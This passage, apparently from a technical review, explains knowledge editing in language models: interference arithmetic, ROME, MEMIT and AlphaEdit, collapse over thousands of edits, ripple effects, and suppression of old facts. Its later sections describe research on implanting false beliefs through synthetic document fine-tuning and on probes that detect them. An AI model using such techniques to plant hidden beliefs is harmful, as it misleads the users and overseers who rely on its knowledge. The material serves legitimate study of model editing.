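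so weights from inactive units stay put. Suppose that an old item produces the hidden activity (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and a new one (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), an example French uses, and that the output is simply a weighted sum of these activities. One training step on the new item moves each item's output in proportion to the dot product of its pattern with the new pattern:

- new item: 0.04 + 0 + 1 + 0.04 = 1.08
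- old item: 0.04 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.96

The old answer moves 89 per cent as far as the new one, which is an unintended side effect. If the patterns were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), their dot product would be zero and the old answer would not move.

French tested the idea by reducing the overlap through "activation sharpening", which slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units during training, lowers that of the others, and adjusts the incoming weights to match. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. It did badly when first tested on one of the old associations, so French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn that association and averaged the count over twenty runs.

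| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Overlap rose and fell roughly in step with relearning time. As one would expect, the best result came with two highly active units out of eight, which allow 28 possible patterns. One active unit allows only eight, too few for twelve associations. However, these figures measure how quickly the network recovered an old answer, while an editor needs the network not to lose that answer at all.

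Better evidence for French's explanation comes from a method that isn't designed to reduce overlap. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, reports that when Phil Hetherington first trained networks on a large body of similar material, new items produced more distinct hidden patterns and interference almost disappeared. So the dramatic forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment may be partly due to how little their network had learned beforehand.

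### The same overlap supports generalisation

A look-up table, which stores every item in its own slot, never suffers from interference. But it can't answer a question that isn't in the table. Network A could. Its training included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", and it correctly judged the second to be true. It also correctly rejected "Cats have scales". The input codes explain where the help came from:

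cats have legs = cats have fur + dogs have legs − dogs have fur

All three propositions on the right were in the training set, and together they determine the total input to each hidden unit for the proposition on the left. The same kind of equation made "Cats have fleas" hard to remove. The sharing that lets the network generalize from dogs to cats also prevents an editor from changing one claim about cats in isolation.

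The dot products above can be read the same way. A movement of 89 per cent is useful generalisation if the old answer should change with the new one, and collateral change if it should stay the same.

French considered the trade-off between forgetting and generalisation inevitable, but results that Stephan Lewandowsky presented at the 1993 workshop suggest that it is less strict. In his simulations, activation sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation, whereas methods that made each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs did harm it. According to French, however, sharpening stopped working on large sets of items because the network ran out of distinct patterns. It therefore matters which items overlap, as well as how much. A network might benefit from representing cats and dogs with overlapping patterns while keeping both separate from fish, but that overlap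 would still make it harder for an editor to change something about cats alone.

### Two kinds of holism

People sometimes describe beliefs as holistic, meaning that one can't change without others. This can mean two different things.

Content holism is the view that what a belief means, or whether it makes sense to hold it, depends on other beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues accept a mild version, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. Egan goes further with the example of Henry, who has forgotten that he unplugged the phone. Henry has also lost the beliefs that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, so strictly speaking, people don't lose beliefs one at a time either.

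Storage holism, in which beliefs share the same units and weights, is the only kind of holism that is a fact about the network. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes it as common in networks trained to recognise many different patterns, where the information for one pattern is stored on top of the information for the others.

Beliefs that share storage need not be related in content. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" use the same hidden units even though their content is almost unrelated. If Henry's beliefs were instead stored as a list of sentences, one could delete "I unplugged the phone" and leave every other entry intact, including "Nobody can reach me by phone", which Henry ought to give up because nothing now supports it. Reducing overlap in storage would therefore limit unintended changes to other beliefs, but it wouldn't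 produce the further changes that the edit logically requires.

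## What happens to other facts when one fact is rewritten?

An editor can rewrite a fact in a language model without retraining the model, because a formula gives the necessary change to the weights. The same formula shows how much the edit will alter every other fact stored in those weights.

### A layer as a memory

The MLP block in each layer has two matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear step, turns a token's activation into the activities of thousands of hidden units. The second matrix, W, turns those activities into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat the hidden activities as a key k and the output as a value v, so that W works as a memory:

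Wk = v

At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower, and the value is what the block adds to the activation about it, such as its being in Paris. (The attention block has keys and values of its own, which are unrelated to these.)

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), moves the tower to Rome in three steps:

1. The editor runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the hidden activities at the last token. This average is the key k\*.
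2. The editor searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when the block outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. The editor replaces W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk\* = v\*.

Many matrices Ŵ satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the rest of the memory least. If the columns of K are the keys already in the memory and the columns of V are their values, ROME minimises the total squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to that condition.

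The derivation assumes that the original W was the best fit without the condition, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The condition adds one term, in which Λ is a vector still to be found:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Requiring Ŵk\* = v\* then gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The matrix added to W is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. C is a measure of which hidden units tend to be active together, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

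To find the effect on another fact, multiply the added matrix by that fact's key k:

change in value = p × (v\* − Wk\*), where p = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

Every other value moves along the same line as the edited value, by a fraction p of the distance. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls the total of these changes over many edits the interference term. Without C, p would depend on the plain dot product of the edited fact's key and the other fact's key, as in the arithmetic behind catastrophic interference. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many keys share.

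### The Louvre and Notre-Dame

Suppose keys and values each have two entries. The memory stores the Eiffel Tower under the key (2, 1) and the Louvre under the key (2, −1). The first entry of a value stands for Paris and the second for Rome, so both sights start with the value (1, 0). The edit changes the tower's value to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1).

With the plain dot product, p for the Louvre would be (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The Louvre's value would become (0.4, 0.6), so the model would be more likely to place it in Rome than in Paris.

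For these two keys, C has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applying C⁻¹ divides the first entry by 8 and the second by 2, so

p = (4/8 − 1/2) / (4/8 + 1/2) = 0

and the Louvre doesn't move at all. The edit acts only on what distinguishes the two keys.

Adding Notre-Dame at (2, 0), also with the value (1, 0), raises the first diagonal entry of C to 12, and p becomes −0.2 for the Louvre and 0.4 for Notre-Dame. Notre-Dame's value changes to (0.6, 0.4), and the Louvre's to (1.2, −0.2). The weighting can cancel all spill when the keys are linearly independent, but three keys in two dimensions can't be. Real memories have the same problem. According to *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), editors usually estimate C from about 100,000 facts, and a key has far fewer entries than that.

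### From ROME to AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time and uses the same C throughout, so it makes no allowance for facts inserted earlier. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. It also drops the strict condition on the new facts. Instead, it minimises the error on the new keys K₁ plus the error on the keys to be preserved, K₀, which gives

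Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the matrix added to W and V₁ holds the new values. When new and old keys overlap, neither side gets exactly the values it should. The method runs out of room when the overlaps are so large that the compromise leaves new facts half inserted or old ones badly shifted.

AlphaEdit gives the preserved facts priority. It looks for directions that the preserved keys don't use, and projects every edit onto them with a matrix P. Since PK₀ = 0, the preserved values stay exactly the same:

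(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Further terms discourage large changes and changes to facts from earlier edits. The guarantee of preservation covers only the keys on the list. Suppose the editor in the example lists only Notre-Dame. Its key uses only the first entry, so the edit must act through the second. Notre-Dame then does not move, but the Louvre moves as far as the tower does, in the opposite direction, to (2, −1).

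It is also only approximate, because real keys use almost every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. Edits are therefore limited to directions that the preserved keys barely use, and each edit takes up some of that room.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of false facts that Meng and colleagues devised. The first two columns below show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for neighbouring subjects.

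| | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each test compares two answers, so a model that ranked them at random would score about 50 per cent on every test. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model scored close to that. It did much better after AlphaEdit, but its score on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points, despite AlphaEdit's proof.

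### Thousands of edits

Small side effects add up over a long sequence of edits. Suppose p is typically 0.01 and the edits push in unrelated directions. Their combined effect on one other fact grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 edits move it by about 0.01 × 100 = 1, as far as an edit intended for it. If they all push in the same direction, 100 edits are enough. Hu and colleagues add that the earliest edits are disturbed most, because the most edits come after them.

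Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 46 and 52 per cent on all three measures, which is what random ranking would produce. GPT-J had recovered to 98 per cent on the edited prompts by 10,000 edits, but they couldn't tell whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the test.

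Editing also reduced general ability. Over 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on a test of yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it became much worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The edited models were already writing incoherent text at 2,000 edits, although a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

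How well the method works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B preferred the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and its score on neighbouring facts fell by only four points. But the edits had little effect in Phi-3 (49 per cent) or Gemma 2 (45 per cent). Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma 2 breaks the method's assumptions by rescaling the MLP block's output before adding it to the activation.

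The strongest recent methods withstand more edits, and they limit the accumulation in different ways. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*More Edits, More Stable*, 2026) examined UltraEdit and RLEdit, two methods from 2025 that still worked after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. For each edit, these methods calculate how the block's output should change. They then subtract the average over all edits so far and divide by the standard deviation, which removes much of what the edits have in common. Performance collapsed without this normalisation. When it was used, the methods did better on the second half of a sequence of edits if they had already made the first half, because the early edits had improved the averages.

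Ma and colleagues prove that successive updates become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size. The proof assumes that all edits come from the same distribution and that the averages gradually stabilize, so it doesn't cover a sudden switch to a different kind of fact.

Other methods restrict where an edit can act. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the loss of general ability to distortion of each weight matrix's dominant directions, along which it has its largest effects. Its method, REVIVE, removes the parts of an update that would interfere with these directions, which limits edits that need them. With *HiEdit* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B stayed close to its original level on most general tasks after 10,000 edits and still performed strongly after 20,000. With the comparison methods, its performance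 declined sharply after 5,000 edits.

Much of the damage comes from making edits one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits, whereas calculating all the edits together still worked at 10,000. The paper then derives a sequential method that keeps a running matrix summarising all preserved and edited keys. After each edit, the weights are exactly the same as if the editor had inserted every fact so far in one batch.

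They also prove upper limits on the size of the edited weights. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for ROME and MEMIT, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that take earlier edits into account. For the new method it stays constant, although rounding errors can build up in practice. Stable weights don't guarantee clean edits, because the joint calculation is still a compromise between overlapping keys. It can do badly even on a small batch if the facts are too alike.

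### Why some facts interfere more than others

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, tested this with 200 statements of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", 100 in French and 100 in Chinese. They edited Llama 3 8B with MEMIT using all the French statements, all the Chinese ones, or 50 of each. As a control, they used 100 facts on assorted subjects, translated into the same languages.

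| Facts edited | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Assorted | 86% |
| Capitals, French | 71% |
| Capitals, Chinese | 64% |
| Capitals, both languages | 56% |

AlphaEdit showed a similar pattern. The experiment measured how often the edits succeeded, not how they affected facts outside the batch, but each edit in a batch could interfere with the others. The result fits the formula, since statements built on one template are likely to have similar keys and to push in similar directions. However, capitals are also better known than most facts, so they may be harder to overwrite for that reason.

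Yu and colleagues' method steers activations instead of rewriting weights. It estimates the directions that similar but unrelated statements share, and removes those directions from each edit. In a test of 2,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 83 per cent on neighbouring facts, compared with 67 per cent for AlphaEdit, and matched AlphaEdit on the edits themselves. MEMIT did better on neighbouring facts, at 88 per cent, but its new facts carried over to only 70 per cent of rewordings.

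Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p directly, using the keys of 128 facts in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had exceptions. Hu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to superposition, which prevents the keys from all being perpendicular even after C has rescaled them. Within a model family, larger models had weaker overlap, as one would expect if they have more room to separate the keys.

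Hu and colleagues found that in the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so giving one of them a new native language there would also give it to the other. They suggest that the model links the two because both were native speakers of Russian. But p was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies. A simpler explanation for both results may be that the names in each pair end in the same characters.

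The names in each pair do share an ending. The editor reads the key at the last token, which is probably the same for both names. In GPT-J, the first MLP block works in parallel with the first attention block, so it receives no information from earlier tokens and produces the same key for any two names with the same last token. Editing a later layer avoids this problem, though Hu and colleagues found that overlap is generally stronger in later layers.

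### When an edit breaks a shared structure

The formula describes one matrix, but the damage also depends on what the rest of the network does with the altered values. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a small network trained on invented facts. They arranged 2,048 entities in three separate circular orders. Each fact identified the entity one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the circles. A two-layer transformer learned these facts with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy, and its activations formed rings that matched the circles.

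The researchers then used ROME to insert false facts that moved an answer one to four steps along a circle. The table shows the effect on a circle whose facts the edits were meant to preserve. Distortion is the change in the distances between all the entities' activations, relative to the original distances.

| Steps moved | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
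| 2 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the network's own mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss. Because the circles were independent of one another, the damage must come from shared storage rather than from what the edited fact meant.

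The spill formula partly explains this pattern, because the change to other facts is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, which is probably larger for a longer move around the ring. But it doesn't explain why the loss jumps from 2 points at one step to 67 at two. Later parts of the network may keep working after a small shift but fail beyond a threshold, much as the output in the weekday experiments switched suddenly between days.

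A large model showed the same tendency more mildly. Nishi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 36 false facts about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the model's ring-shaped representation of the months became distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. These edits contradict much of the model's knowledge of the calendar, so they are a harsher test than changing the location of one monument.

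### Popular facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, asked which real facts are most at risk. They built a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, with links between facts that share an entity. A fact counts as popular if many other facts have the same answer. They inserted false facts into four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters, using LoRA fine-tuning instead of a formula, and looked for other answers that changed from correct to incorrect.

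In all four models, popular facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong after a nearby update, even when the updated fact was rare. Updating a popular fact also tended to do more damage to other facts, but this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Similar names explain little of the damage, because pairs of entities with very similar names made up less than 1 per cent of the total. In those pairs, 64 per cent of the answers flipped, compared with about 35 per cent in pairs with dissimilar names.

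The researchers suspect that popular facts share their storage or retrieval routes with more of the model's other knowledge. Alternatively, a model may get some of these facts right by guessing a common answer, such as "the United States", and a guess is easier to disrupt than a well-learned fact.

Popularity helps in choosing which facts to protect during an edit. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers on a small set of unrelated facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 80 per cent with no penalty to 75 per cent when they chose those facts at random, and to 68 per cent when they chose popular ones. Even 68 per cent is far too much damage for a targeted edit. Without the penalty, 94 per cent of answers flipped for facts one link away from the update and 75 per cent for facts five links away, so most of the damage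 had little to do with how closely the facts were connected.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

ROME changes a middle layer because of an experiment called causal tracing, which has three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the model usually fails to answer "Seattle".
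3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one of the original activations, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and chose one of those layers to edit.

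Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that a fact is not necessarily easiest to edit in the layer where tracing finds it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average (58.5 per cent), yet tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Because each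 layer adds its output to a running sum, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute.

Later studies mostly support them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three wordings it used. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that several layers have to process a fact before the model can use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the match between tracing and the best layers for editing varies between models, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 in one model, Dream. An editor can choose a layer without tracing, because the best layer seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer is best for most facts.

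A successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location, or that it was stored separately from other facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at randomly chosen places in a model and found that it could change behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

### When facts behave as if they were separate

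A network can store facts separately if its design gives each one a specific location. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model whose memory consists of many small units called experts. When the model looked up a fact, one expert carried 93 to 98 per cent of the weight, and interfering with a different expert left the fact intact.

Ordinary language models have no such addresses, so whether a fact is separate depends on which other facts it is compared with. A fact about the tower can be almost independent of one about a mountain in Peru but closely tied to one about the Louvre. Before making a ROME edit, an editor can calculate p for any fact on a list. If p is large, the editor can choose another layer or add the fact to the preserved set. This works best for a few edits at a time, with small changes in value and keys that have little in common. For thousands of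 edits, the evidence favours calculating them jointly, or using a method that gives the same result.

An edit with a small p can still damage other facts, because later layers may respond sharply to a slight shift. A small p also doesn't produce the further changes that the edit entails.

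## Do the consequences of an edited fact change with it?

An edit can be too narrow as well as too broad. If a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still recommends the Paris metro for getting there, the edit has changed one answer and little else. ROME's formula makes this likely, because a clean edit does not change the value stored under the key for Rome. The edit therefore should not make the model more likely to mention the tower when someone asks what to see in Rome.

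### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the changes to other facts that an edit entails. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. The paper illustrates them with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the question asks for | Should the answer change? |
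|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | Yes, to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Yes, to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Yes, to include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name) | Yes, to include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings, such as Tyka Nelson | No |
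| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand, so a low score can't be due to a failed edit or missing knowledge. ROME, MEMIT and a third weight-editing method had average scores between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts. New facts carried over to other names for the same subject at least 87 per cent of the time. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 27 per cent on logical consequences and 38 per cent on each kind of two-step question. Scores were lower for popular subjects, which have more facts that need to change. On GPT-J, ROME scored 54 per cent on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

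Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged and began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This scored 29 points higher than ROME on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-3 averaged 78 to 90 per cent with it. The models could evidently work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so the weakness was in how the edits stored it.

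MQuAKE, a benchmark Zhong and colleagues published the same year, focuses on questions with several steps, like the one about the mayor of the tower's city. These questions remain hard for newer methods. In the SUIT results described earlier, a model edited with AlphaEdit never got one kind of two-step question right.

An edit can also be too narrow and too broad at once. Luo and colleagues used the KnowledgeSmith framework to measure both faults. They arranged facts from four school subjects in hierarchies, with broad topics at the top and specific cases at the bottom. They then updated the facts in 13 models using AlphaEdit and ReLearn, an unlearning method that here taught a replacement fact instead of just erasing the old one. Finally, they sorted the models' mistakes on open-ended questions.

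| Failure | AlphaEdit | ReLearn |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains (under-forgetting) | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts change when they shouldn't (over-spreading) | 35% | 15% |
| New and related facts contradict each other | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | 18% | 10% |

ReLearn's main fault was leaving old knowledge in place, whereas AlphaEdit more often disturbed related facts, though it also left old knowledge behind in a fifth of cases. The AlphaEdit column adds up to more than 100 per cent, so one mistake can apparently count under several headings. KnowledgeSmith is inconsistent about whether over-spreading is worse for broad topics or specific cases, so it doesn't settle which edits need the most care.

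The same fact can change in one direction but not in the other. Luo and colleagues tested each relation in both directions, as in "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has capital Paris". As they trained the models on more examples, accuracy on the direct questions levelled off or fell, while the models retained contradictory knowledge when tested in reverse.

### Is the old fact still there?

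Edits may have weak ripple effects because they never removed the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by trying to recover original facts after ROME and MEMIT edits. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as an edited weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights where the mask has a one and sets the rest to zero.

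They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits, with three aims:

- the model should rate the original answer likelier than the new one;
- the mask should delete as few weights as possible;
- the model's output should otherwise stay close to that of the unedited model.

They trained another mask for MEMIT in the same way, then tested the masks on edits to facts not used in training. If every edit depended on different weights, one mask could not undo them all.

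In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, deleting 10 to 15 per cent of the edited matrix reversed 68 to 82 per cent of new ROME edits. For MEMIT, deleting 4.5 to 9 per cent of one edited matrix reversed 70 to 78 per cent. After the deletions, the model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases. A fixed pattern of deletions can't contain facts about new subjects, so the recovery is strong evidence that the original facts survived elsewhere in the network. The result also fits the earlier finding that many layers may store the same fact, since ROME changes only one layer.

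Holmov and colleagues then looked at how the edits had hidden those facts. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block contributed about 35 times as much to the answer as it did for an ordinary fact. Attention blocks in later layers responded strongly to this signal, while later MLP blocks behaved much as they had before the edit. With the mask in place, the excess attention disappeared. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT work by redirecting attention, which suppresses retrieval of the old fact without changing the fact itself.

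The evidence for suppression is better than the evidence that attention causes it, because the mask acts on the MLP weights and so removes both the oversized signal and attention's response to it. Blocking only the response would test this more directly. When the researchers made new ROME edits with the mask already active, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so most edits need the masked weights, but more than a third still worked without them.

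Suppression also explains only part of the errors in ripple effects. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors for each of three models after ROME edits and found the original answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, the model gave a different wrong answer, wrote something irrelevant, or said the answer was unknown. If the edits had only suppressed the old fact, and it resurfaced in related questions, most errors would have repeated the original answer. The sample may have included questions whose original answer was still correct, which would lower the share of original answers among the errors, but many edits seem to impair the model's ability to reach the right answer as well as suppress the old one.

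### Editing a model that reasons aloud

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an old fact more chances to reappear. Luo and colleagues report that this reasoning can help an edit generalise but may also bring back more of the old knowledge. The usual tests can miss this because many of them feed the model the target answer piece by piece and check whether it predicts each next piece, so the model never writes any reasoning of its own.

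In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let edited models write freely and had another model judge both the reasoning and the answer. The questions were about pictures, and the edits gave new identities to the things shown. An answer counted as a success only if it matched the edit and the reasoning relied on the edited fact. They describe three kinds of failure.

Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images, normally separates its reasoning from its answer in a fixed format. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE (a method that trains substitute weights), it never produced that format correctly. But only 28 per cent of the fine-tuned model's outputs were garbled or repetitive, compared with 68 per cent for WISE, and the fine-tuned model still succeeded on 69 per cent of questions that showed a different photograph of an edited subject.

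In **cognitive dissonance**, the model's reasoning mentions the edited fact, then rejects it because of the picture. In one example, the picture shows the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and the edit identifies it as Brasenose College, Oxford. When the new fact was in the prompt, Vision-R1 succeeded 57 per cent of the time if the picture was compatible with the edit and 11 per cent if it was not. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 99.7 and 92 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to explicit reasoning, but their results suggest that it is not the only cause, because Qwen2.5-VL, which also has no built-in reasoning stage, scored only 24 and 6 per cent.

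In **shallow internalisation**, the edit works for the original question and almost nothing else. In Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE, which keeps edits in an external look-up table, succeeded on 91 per cent of the original questions, but on 0.2 per cent when the question was reworded and 0.3 per cent when the photograph was different.

The methods differed more on questions with several steps. Models used the new identity as a step in their reasoning at most 0.4 per cent of the time when edited with GRACE or LiveEdit (another method that adds components to the model), or when given the fact in the prompt. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL did so in 62.5 per cent of cases where the picture contradicted the edit. Huang and colleagues' method, CRANE, looks up the relevant edit and trains the model to follow it even when the picture contradicts it. CRANE raised the figure to 97 per cent, but only 41 per cent of the final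 answers were correct, so a model can use an edited fact and still get its consequences wrong.

The second failure may not always be a failure. If a picture plainly shows one building and a line of text calls it another, doubt is reasonable. The edited fact comes with no evidence, so a model that reasons well has grounds to reject it.

### Teaching a belief through documents

Another approach, synthetic document fine-tuning, gives the target model evidence for the new fact. The editor writes a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, and a language model turns it into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The target model then trains on these documents as it would on ordinary text.

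Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested how deeply the model held the belief in three ways:

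- **Generality:** does the model use the fact when the question does not mention it? For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Robustness:** does the belief survive a warning that the model has just learned something false, or a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it?
- **Internal representation:** does a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classify the implanted fact as true?

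AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of test. Prompting did well on generality, but the belief often did not hold up when challenged. Document training usually passed all three, and giving a reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to think critically made almost no difference. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. The researchers had to split each description into single sentences for it, although giving it more versions of each sentence did not consistently help.

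Variety in the documents mattered more than the size of the change to the weights. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of one description, it answered direct questions about as well as before but applied the fact much less in related tasks. A LoRA update of rank one, the same rank as ROME's, implanted strong beliefs if training lasted long enough. The two updates are not equally small, because LoRA can update many matrices and ROME updates one. But ROME is designed to produce one answer, while training on varied documents rewards the model for using the fact in many contexts.

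More plausible beliefs took hold better. The model accepted invented recent events, such as a golfer's decision to turn down a rival league, but its belief in blatant falsehoods was fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well the belief took hold, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures.

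Even robust implanted beliefs could be detectable. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a statement, because the probe may respond to something else about the documents, such as how unusually often they express surprise.

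Implanting beliefs more deeply also has side effects. Without precautions, the trained models brought up the implanted topic in answers to loosely related questions. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix greatly reduced this but did not eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

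Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact. At test time, they put a new false fact in the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt 86 per cent of the time on simple questions, up from 9 per cent before training. This model kept most of its ability to tell real from invented, but it gave up its beliefs more easily when a user pushed back. In these experiments, the method that produced the firmest beliefs also did more damage to the model's ability to tell real from invented.

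### What should follow from a changed fact?

All these tests assume that someone knows which changes an edit entails. Hase and colleagues argue that these changes are often undefined, because an edit can be consistent with several possible worlds and because what a rational agent should conclude from a new fact depends on its other beliefs.

Suppose an editor tells a model that Arthur Green studied at a school of architecture. Should the model now think that he is an architect? The laws of probability give

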